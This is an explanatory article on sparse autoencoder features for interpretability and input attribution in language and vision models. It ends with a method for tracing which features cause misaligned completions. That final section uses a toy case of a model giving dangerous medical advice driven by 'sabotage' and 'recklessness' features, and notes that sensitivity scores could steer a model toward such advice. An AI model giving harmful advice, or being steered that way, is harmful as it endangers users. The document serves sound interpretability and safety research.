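# Sparse Autoencoder Features for Input Attribution and for Splitting Text and Images into Concepts

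## How a sparse autoencoder works and what attribution means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Many of these features match a concept a person can name, such as a particular bridge, a bug in a piece of code, or the apostrophe before an "s". Most of the early work, from 2023 on, was on language models. Researchers have since applied the method to models that classify or generate images.

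A model's activity in this form can be used for attribution and decomposition. Attribution scores how much each word of a prompt, each region of a picture or each feature contributed to a given output. Decomposition splits a text or an image into concepts, usually to turn one of them up, down or off without changing the rest.

### Tokens, patches and activation vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector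 that came in, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They often attach SAEs to it because it carries everything one layer passes to the next.

Many vision models work the same way, but on patches (small squares of the image) instead of tokens. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, each patch has an activation vector of 768 numbers, which the SAE represents using a dictionary of 8,192 features.

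A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a grid of random numbers. In most systems, the grid represents a compressed image rather than pixels. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token. The model then runs the same network repeatedly, and at each denoising step it estimates the noise left in the grid and removes part of it. The network is either a U-Net, whose layers shrink the grid and then enlarge it again, or a diffusion transformer, which cuts the grid into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The prompt usually enters through cross-attention, in which each patch receives a weighted mix of the prompt's token vectors, with the largest weights on the tokens that match it best. Some newer diffusion transformers instead process text tokens and patches in one shared attention operation. Each activation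 vector in a diffusion model therefore belongs to a particular layer, patch and denoising step.

### Why single neurons seemed to mix concepts

A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP that outputs one number. Early attempts to label neurons, the obvious choice of unit, found some that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

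The leading explanation was superposition, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The residual stream of the small model Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so it has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network with more concepts than that can still give each its own direction if the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes problems only when many concepts are present at once, so this works well if each concept is rare. On this hypothesis, individual neurons need not represent anything. But a method might recover the concepts by finding a set of directions such that every activation vector can be rebuilt from just a few of them.

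Some later work defends neurons as units for interpreting models. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its canonical examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have different meanings on different inputs. One neuron they studied adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. Even so, these results weaken the claim that interpreting a model requires a learned dictionary, and researchers still dispute whether a dictionary's features are the model's own units.

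### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two steps. The encoder multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a selection rule $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the coefficient of one feature, a measure of how strongly that feature is present. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each scaled by its coefficient:

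$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The dictionary has more directions than $x$ has dimensions, often many times more. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for encoding and decoding, so the same direction detects a feature and adds it to the reconstruction. SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights soon became more common.

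Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that use many features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways.

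Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the decoder directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, each of length one, the encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. The vector $(3,4)$ then has the scores 3, 4 and $0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$. The first two features, with coefficients 3 and 4, rebuild the vector exactly, and so does the third alone, with coefficient 5. A penalty on the number of active features is 2 for the pair and 1 for the single feature, and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so both penalties favor the single feature. This is the right description if the third direction stands for a concept that the model uses.

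### Three rules for choosing the active features

The earliest SAEs for language models used ReLU, which keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero. Applied to the scores 3, 4 and 5, it keeps all three, and the reconstruction is $(6,8)$, twice as long as it should be. The encoder can use negative biases to turn off the surplus features. With a bias of $-4.5$ on each, only the third stays active, but its coefficient falls from 5 to 0.5 and the reconstruction shrinks to $(0.3,0.4)$. Training finds a better compromise than this, but the conflict remains because, under ReLU, one number determines both whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

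The L1 penalty usually used with ReLU makes matters worse by lowering the coefficients. The penalty is the sum of the coefficients, and designers chose it because it provides a usable gradient, unlike a count of active features. For $(3,4)$ and the third feature alone, the loss with coefficient $c$ is $(5-c)^2+\lambda c$, which is lowest at $c=5-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$ the best coefficient is 4.5 instead of 5, so the SAE understates a feature it has identified correctly. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it affects any attribution score that uses the coefficient as a factor.

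TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models and dropped the penalty, since TopK already fixes how many features are active. Implementations usually add a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the features. With $k=1$, the SAE with the toy dictionary keeps only the score of 5 and returns $(3,4)$ exactly. The vector $(3,3.5)$ has scores 3, 3.5 and 4.6. The third feature again has the highest score, so the SAE returns $4.6\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.76,3.68)$, with an error of $(0.24,-0.18)$.

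JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for SAEs to separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strong it is, and also replaced the L1 penalty with a direct count of active features. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny shift in one leaves the loss on almost every example unchanged and so yields no gradient. The average loss over many examples does change, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated its slope from the scores just around the threshold. Raising a threshold switches the feature off in borderline cases, which makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each case. The threshold settles where these two effects balance.

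The table applies these rules to the toy dictionary, with a bias of $-4.5$ for ReLU and a threshold of 4.5 for JumpReLU.

| Vector | ReLU with bias | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (3, 3.5) | (0.06, 0.08) | (2.76, 3.68) | (2.76, 3.68) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1.32, 1.76) | (0, 0) |

In the last row, TopK activates its one feature even though the match is weak, whereas JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this variation as the difference between the two rules. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested both on the language model Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. At equal sparsity, they found JumpReLU's reconstructions at least as accurate as TopK's, and often slightly better. Randomly chosen features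 were about equally easy to interpret under both rules.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error $(0.24,-0.18)$ has a length of 0.3, compared with 4.6 for the vector itself. Although small, the error distinguishes $(3,3.5)$ from other vectors with the same score on the third feature. If a later layer depends on that difference, an explanation in terms of active features will not show it.

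In large models, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct is substantial. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the original activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, where 0% is the model's performance with all activation vectors at that layer set to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the vectors damages the model so much that even a poor SAE scores well.

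Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k=1$ could give every possible vector its own feature, which would reduce the error to zero but reveal no structure. Reconstruction quality is therefore a necessary check, but evaluating an SAE also requires examining what its features mean and do.

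*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) made that case widely known. Cunningham and colleagues had used models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

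The same study also documented the method's limits. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature. The concepts also changed with dictionary size. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift in the Anthropic team's work over the previous year, away from fully decomposing models and towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

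### Where a feature's label comes from

Training produces directions and numbers but does not name the features. To name a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text or images through the model and collect the examples on which the feature's coefficient is highest. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an output-based method, which compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's output vocabulary and lists the words whose probability the direction raises most.

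Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so a language model generally writes the labels. In a pipeline that the research group EleutherAI published in July 2024, the model labels a feature from passages in which the tokens that activate it are marked. For one feature, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggests that it responds to idioms. To test the label, a second query gives it to the model with a mix of unseen passages and asks the model to pick out those that activate the feature.

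Such tests can show that a label is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". EleutherAI found that labels written from the strongest examples alone tend to be too narrow, and that examples from the whole range of coefficients give better labels. When it asked a model to write new sentences to fit each label, none of the sentences activated the feature for a significant fraction of labels.

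A feature's weak activations can also fail to match its label. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of each of several features against the proposed label. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, essentially all strong activations were on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. For some features, the input explains almost nothing. EleutherAI describes one that is active on miscellaneous function words and punctuation, and its role becomes clear only from the words it promotes: "her", "she" and "herself".

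A label is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, and it can be wrong even when the feature works well inside the model. A claim like "the output depended on the idiom feature" is uncertain both because the attribution may be wrong and because the label may be wrong. A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), doesn't need separate labels. It trains one language model to describe a whole activation vector in prose and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training does not directly optimize the descriptions for faithfulness, so they also need independent checks.

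### Interventions and attribution scores

The most direct test of a feature's role is to change it and measure how the output changes. Ablation does this by setting the feature to zero or to its average value. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes and found that this mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete possessives and words like "let's".

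Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues used a similar method, clamping, which holds the feature's coefficient at a chosen value. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering shows how a feature can change an output, but it doesn't show that the feature was responsible for an output in which it was weak or absent.

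Ablation requires a new run of the model for each part tested, and a long prompt in a model with millions of features has many parts. The other standard methods compute scores by rule, and they can disagree even on a trivial case. One such case is the output $y=a^2b$ with inputs $a=2$ and $b=3$, which gives $y=12$. Ablating either input to zero reduces the output from 12 to 0.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. It needs only one backward pass for all inputs, but it assumes that this rate stays the same as the input goes to zero. Here it gives 24 to $a$ and 12 to $b$, which add up to three times the actual output.

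Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the rate along a straight path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input. The scores, 8 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, then add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path. The method requires a series of gradient computations instead of one, and its result depends on the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders of adding the inputs one at a time. If two inputs produce an output of 12 together and 0 otherwise, each gets 6. Computing the values exactly requires the output for every subset of inputs, which means over a million runs for 20 tokens, so in practice researchers estimate them by sampling.

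Relevance propagation starts with the output's value and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. If a unit with relevance 5 received contributions of 6 and 4, a simple proportional rule passes back 3 and 2. Multiplications, including those inside attention, need their own rules, and the scores for $a$ and $b$ would depend on the rule chosen. The technique is still in use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a tool for reading concepts out of intermediate layers that uses relevance propagation in its backward passes.

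## Where a feature is active and which inputs make it active

The target of an attribution method is usually the model's output, but it can also be the coefficient of a single feature. The scores then show which parts of the input made the feature active. These parts make up the feature's effective receptive field. An activation map is a heat map of the feature's coefficient at every patch, so it shows where the feature is active rather than which inputs made it active. The two regions often coincide, and many studies of vision models use the activation map as a stand-in for the effective receptive field.

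### Activation maps

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the vision transformers CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Their tool lets a user select patches of an image. It adds up each feature's coefficients over those patches, picks the features with the highest totals, and shows other images on which those features are most active, with the active patches highlighted. One CLIP feature was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of Copacabana's sidewalk, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. A DINOv2 feature was active on the same Brazilian images, but the images that activated it most strongly were of lamps, which showed that its apparent match with Brazil was false.

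*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchSAE, which maps where in an image each feature is active. The version of CLIP they use divides an image into 14 × 14 patches and adds a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. PatchSAE gives each of these 197 tokens coefficients for 49,152 features. To display a feature, Lim and colleagues multiply each image patch by the feature's coefficient there, so patches without the feature go dark. To summarize a feature's activity across a whole image, they count the patches where its coefficient exceeds a small threshold. In two pictures of hens in different styles, one feature was active on the hen in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one.

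Such maps need only one run of the model and the SAE, and they can separate several concepts within one picture. But Lim and colleagues call them spatial attribution and describe the highlighted patches as contributing to the concept, which assumes that a patch's activation vector still mainly describes that patch. This assumption remains common. For example, *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image generator, treats the patch where a feature has its largest coefficient as the visual evidence for that feature.

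Interventions on the feature don't test this assumption. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a "blue feathers" feature, CLIP's prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is evidence that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show which patches activated the feature.

### How attention separates place from cause

Attention in a transformer can carry information between any two image patches from the first layer on, whereas each position in a convolutional network, the older design for vision models, draws on a window of the image that grows gradually from layer to layer.

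Suppose an image has three patches, showing sky, a dog and grass. The dog patch holds a signal of strength 4. An attention layer copies this signal across the patches, in a direction that some feature detects. The attention weight on the dog patch is 0.75 for the sky patch, 0.25 for the dog patch itself and 0 for the grass patch, so the feature's coefficients are 3 on the sky, 1 on the dog and 0 on the grass.

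| Patch | Coefficient at this patch | Contribution of this patch to the sky's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 3 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is the activation map, and it suggests a feature for sky. The last column is the effective receptive field at the point where the feature is most active, and it contains only the dog. This calculation holds the attention weights fixed. In a real model, the content of the sky patch helps set its weight of 0.75, so the sky can matter too. Attribution methods differ in whether they count such effects.

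*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) reports an extreme case of this separation in DINOv2. Some of the features that matter most for classifying an image are active everywhere except on the object being classified, but removing the object from the image also removes the activity. An activation map of such a feature therefore highlights the background and not the object that the activity depends on.

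The class token has no place in the image, so an activation map can't show a feature's activation on it. In language models, a feature can be active on one token partly because of another. For example, the previous section's feature for "stop" after "don't" has its high coefficient on "stop", but "don't" is part of the cause.

### Causal Feature Explanation

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) proposed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), a method for finding these causes. For a given feature and image, CaFE uses the feature's coefficient at one token, normally the token where it is highest, as the target of an attribution method.

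The first step back is through the SAE's encoder. In the toy dictionary of the previous section, the third feature's coefficient of 5 for the vector $(3,4)$ splits into $0.6\times3=1.8$ from the first number and $0.8\times4=3.2$ from the second. CaFE then passes these amounts back through the layers of the vision transformer. For this it uses AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation with special rules for attention. At the bottom, every patch $p$ of the image $I$ has a score $A(p\mid f_k,I)$ for the coefficient $f_k$ of feature $k$. The effective receptive field is the map of these scores:

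$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I)=\{(p,\;A(p\mid f_k,I)) : p\in I\}$$

Any other attribution method can supply the scores instead. Each map costs a forward and a backward pass.

The paper's main example is a feature that Han and colleagues labeled "Despair". In one picture, its highest coefficient is on a patch of background floor, but its effective receptive field highlights a heap of spilled pills some distance away. Han and colleagues report that the feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face occur together. The receptive field of another feature, which had looked like a detector for open mouths, showed that the feature also needed eyes and a nose, which suggests the label "roaring face". A map of scores only partly supports these claims about combinations, because it shows that two regions both contribute but not what happens when one is missing.

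Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, add an example in which the activation map is nearly useless. One feature's most active patches seemed arbitrary, but its receptive fields covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the feature appears to represent "three". They also traced a class-token feature to the green areas of the images that activate it.

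### Testing the receptive fields

Han and colleagues checked the scores with an insertion test on CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model. They started with a blank image, added patches of the original in order of score, and measured how much of the feature's coefficient had returned after each addition. A good ranking restores the coefficient early, which gives a large area under the recovery curve. In the toy image, with fixed attention weights, the receptive field ranks the dog first, so one patch restores the full coefficient of 3. The activation map ranks the sky first, which restores nothing, and the dog second. Averaged over the three additions, recovery is 100% for the receptive field and 67% for the activation map.

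On the real model, the receptive fields outperformed the activation maps across layers, with a modest gain even for features that are active where expected. Of the four attribution methods tested, AttnLRP gave the best ranking, and Kim and colleagues report that integrated gradients came close behind. The other two were plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

The test shows whether a few patches are enough to activate a feature, so Kim and colleagues call it a proxy for sufficiency. It doesn't show whether the feature would be inactive without them, since other patches might also activate it. A mostly blank image is also unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so the model may process the inserted patches unusually. Kim and colleagues dropped "causal" from the method's name, now Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, and say that their framework offers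 plausible explanations without claiming formal causal identification. This description is more defensible because the scores come from rules for dividing up a number, and the evidence that they track causes comes from the insertion test.

Han and colleagues measured how common this problem is by checking the first 100 features of each layer and flagging those whose most active patches didn't match their receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, all of them on the class token. The share then rose to a peak of about 14% at layer 22, which fits the idea that attention mixes in more context with each layer. For most of the features examined, then, activation maps pointed to roughly the right place.

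The 14% figure is rough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the manual review is subjective, and a mismatch is an error in the activation map only if the receptive field is right. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of about 9% to 22%, and this sample wasn't random. The SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and their first features tend to be more general. The SAE experiments in both papers used the same CLIP model, so the share could be quite different in other vision transformers.

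A scattered activation map can also come from the SAE itself rather than from attention. Most SAEs encode each patch separately, although neighboring patches usually show the same thing. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that this is why features for things like grass or a staircase often cover their object only in pieces. The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, estimates a patch's coefficients partly from its neighbors and produces more coherent maps. Some features that look non-local may therefore be products of the dictionary. A receptive field can show what activated such a feature, but not whether a better dictionary would have contained it.

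*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to trace a class-token feature back to patch features, and keeps the patch features that are both active and influential. It then shifts the patches' vectors along a combination of their decoder directions and turns the result back into an image to show what the class-token feature responds to.

### Tracing a feature through a language model

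Han and colleagues left language models to future work, but a related method for them already existed. It deals with features of an SAE attached to the output of an MLP. These are hard to trace because the MLP is nonlinear and a feature usually depends on many of its neurons. The method, MLP linearization, replaces the MLP with its slope at one token. If $w$ is the feature's encoder direction and $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, the gradient

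$$n=\nabla_x\,\big(w\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)$$

is a direction in the residual stream, and $n\cdot x$ approximates the feature's score, apart from a constant. In a one-layer model, $x$ is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) and the output of the attention part. The approximate score therefore splits into one term for each. The attention term splits further, because attention adds up weighted contributions from the current and earlier tokens.

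The approximation is local. For example, suppose a feature's score is $\max(0,a+b-1)$, where $a$ comes from the embedding and $b$ from attention. If $a=1$ and $b=2$, the score is 2, both slopes are 1, and the contributions are 1 and 2. If $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, the score and both slopes are 0, so attention appears irrelevant, even though raising $b$ above 1 would activate the feature.

Experiments on models with one or two layers show that linearization can be useful but can also mislead. One feature is active mainly on "is" in passages about theology and politics. Linearization indicated that the embedding and one attention head detect the verb, while another head adds context from words such as "spirit" and "Plato". For a feature active on the ending of "doesn't" and "won't", linearization wrongly indicated that attention hardly mattered. Replacing the attention output with that from a prompt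 without the feature changed the feature's score by 1.12.

The gradients also vary between inputs. For one feature in the two-layer model, the gradients from the 24 highest-scoring of 48 examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with each other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average similarity between these gradients and those from the other 24 examples was only 0.11. A direction computed where the feature is strongly active is therefore of little use for explaining why the feature is inactive on other inputs.

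### Reading a feature from the weights

Once linearization has produced a direction, researchers can compare it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that none of their examples contain. For one feature, the top examples suggested it was active only on an opening bracket followed by an apostrophe, as in Python code, but this comparison also gave a high score to a Hindi character. When the researchers ran the model on that character, it activated the feature, though less strongly.

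Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, drop the example inputs altogether. They compute two lists for each feature, with one score per token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_i = e_i\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_i = \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $W_E$ holds the token embeddings. $W_U$ converts the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before that. The first list estimates which tokens activate the feature. The second estimates which tokens the feature promotes, and researchers also use it to label features.

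Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if the top tokens in its list had similar spellings and embeddings and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. With the second list, an average of about 26% of features per layer met these criteria in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Gemma's ranged from about 50% with looser cutoffs to about 10% with stricter ones. The pattern across layers depended less on the cutoffs. In Llama, the first list was informative in early layers and almost useless after the first third of the model, while the second started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer. In Gemma, which uses the same matrix for $W_E$ and $W_U$, both lists were most informative in the early and late layers.

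The evidence for the second list is stronger. Liu and Deng removed semantic features from running models and found that the scores of the promoted tokens changed far more than when they removed comparable non-semantic features. They note that this can't test the first list, because removing a feature shows what it does once active, not what activated it. As an independent check, they had a language model judge whether the top tokens formed a coherent group. Its judgments agreed well with the automatic criteria, but a coherent list could still be wrong about what activates the feature. Running the model on the listed tokens, as with the Hindi character, would test this more directly.

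Weights can also reveal feature roles that aren't tied to a particular word. Some features change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, or how much attention their own token receives. The passages that activate such a feature may have nothing obvious in common.

The list of activating tokens, however, treats each token in isolation. It could show that a feature is active on "stop" but not that "stop" has to follow "don't", which is easy to see from a few examples. It also doesn't show how often or how strongly the feature is active in ordinary text. In later layers, a token's activation vector contains so much information from context that the token's original embedding is a poor approximation of what the encoder receives, which probably explains why the first list fails there in Llama. Such a list can't be made in the same way for vision models, because image patches don't come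 from a fixed vocabulary.

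## How much a feature contributes to a particular output

A feature can be strongly active and still have little effect on what the model writes next. A question about a medicine may activate features for medicine, for questions and for requests for advice. These features would be just as active whether the model then gave good or bad advice. To find which features contributed to an answer, researchers need to measure each feature's effect on that answer.

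*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a way to measure how much a feature contributes to a particular output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it at OpenAI, on SAEs with about two million features, to investigate which features lead a model to produce undesirable completions (the text it writes after a prompt).

### Replacing a feature with its average

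The measure starts from the loss $L$ of a completion, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A completion with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, so a higher loss means a less likely completion. The contribution of feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is the rise in the loss when its average level replaces its actual level at that token:

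$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L\Big(a_t+\big[(\bar a-a_t)\cdot d_i\big]\,d_i\Big)-L(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ in a middle layer, $d_i$ is the feature's unit-length decoder direction, and $\bar a$ is the average activation vector over a large range of prompts. The dot product $a_t\cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation vector extends along the feature's direction, which we take as the feature's level. The term added to $a_t$ moves the vector along $d_i$ until the feature's level equals its average, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A positive result means that the feature's departure from its average level made the completion more likely.

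Using the average as the baseline matters for features that are nearly always active. Suppose a feature is at level 8 on almost every prompt. Setting it to zero could disrupt the model badly, which would make the feature seem important to every completion. Replacing it with its average changes almost nothing, so by this definition it contributes almost nothing. The measure therefore captures what is unusual about this prompt rather than everything the model needs to work at all.

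### The first-order estimate

With two million features and a 100-token prompt, calculating each feature's effect at each token exactly would take 200 million runs of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate these effects from the slope of the loss.

The gradient $g_t$ is a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss changes with each number in $a_t$. The slope along the feature's direction is $g_t\cdot d_i$. Replacing the feature's level with its average moves it by $(\bar a-a_t)\cdot d_i$. If the slope stays the same along the way, the change in the loss is the slope times this distance:

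$$(\Delta L)_{i,t}\;\approx\;(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((\bar a-a_t)\cdot d_i\big)\;=\;-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\;=\;\delta_{i,t}$$

The last factor is the feature's excess over its average. The minus sign appears because the replacement removes this excess. Averaging $\delta_{i,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt gives one score per feature.

Because $g_t$ doesn't depend on the feature, a single backward pass gives the gradient at every token of the prompt. Each feature then needs only two dot products per token, without running the model again. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution patching* introduced this shortcut for swapping activations between two prompts, where two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

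*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the same shortcut with the SAE's actual coefficients. It also scores the reconstruction error separately, which shows how much of the effect the dictionary misses. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the encoder for simplicity and use dot products instead, which has a side effect when decoder directions overlap.

In the toy dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, a TopK SAE with $k=1$ describes the vector $(3,4)$ by its third feature alone, but the dot products are 3, 4 and 5. If the average is zero and the gradient is $(-0.3,-0.4)$, the slopes along the three directions are $-0.3$, $-0.4$ and $-0.5$, and the scores are 0.9, 1.6 and 2.5. The third feature accounts for the whole estimated effect of 2.5, yet the scores of the other two, which are inactive in the SAE, add up to another 2.5. Scores of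 this kind can rank features, but they don't add up to the total effect, and several features with similar directions can all rank high because of one of them.

### Activation, sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a user asks about a headache pill and the model gives dangerous advice. Three features have the following values at one token of the prompt.

| Feature | Gradient along its direction | Excess over its average | Score |
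|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Sabotage | −3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Recklessness | −0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

The medicine feature is by far the most active, but the loss is hardly sensitive to it. The loss is most sensitive to the sabotage feature, whose level is barely above its average. The recklessness feature has the largest score, $-(-0.4)\times3=1.2$, although it is neither the most active feature nor the one that affects the loss most strongly per unit of activity. If the estimate is right, replacing its level with the average would multiply the probability of the dangerous completion by $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.30. The factors for the other two features are 0.82 and 0.74.

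A ranking by activation would put medicine first, a ranking by sensitivity (the gradient alone) would put sabotage first, and a ranking by contribution puts recklessness first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that sensitivity identifies features that could cause a completion, while contribution identifies features that did. Sensitivity is useful for steering a model towards dangerous advice, because a small push along the sabotage direction would have a large effect, but explaining the advice that the model actually gave requires contribution. Because the aim is to find what caused a completion, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend scoring completions that the model itself sampled. If a person or another model wrote the text, there may be little in the scored model that would have produced it.

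A feature can also contribute by being weaker than usual. If a caution feature is 2 below its average and the gradient along its direction is $+0.5$, its score is $-(0.5)\times(-2)=1$. The score is positive because raising the feature to its average would make the dangerous completion less likely. A high score can therefore belong to a feature that promotes the behavior or to one whose weakness makes it more likely, and the sign of the excess distinguishes them.

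### The difference between two completions

A feature can have a high score without being specific to the undesirable part of a completion. For example, an advice feature might make all advice more likely, good or bad. To remove such effects, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion $C'$ without the undesirable behavior from the same prompt, then subtract the feature's score for $C'$ from its score for the first completion $C$.

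A language model reads from left to right, so the activation vectors on the prompt are the same whichever completion follows. The excess is therefore the same in both scores, and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t-g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

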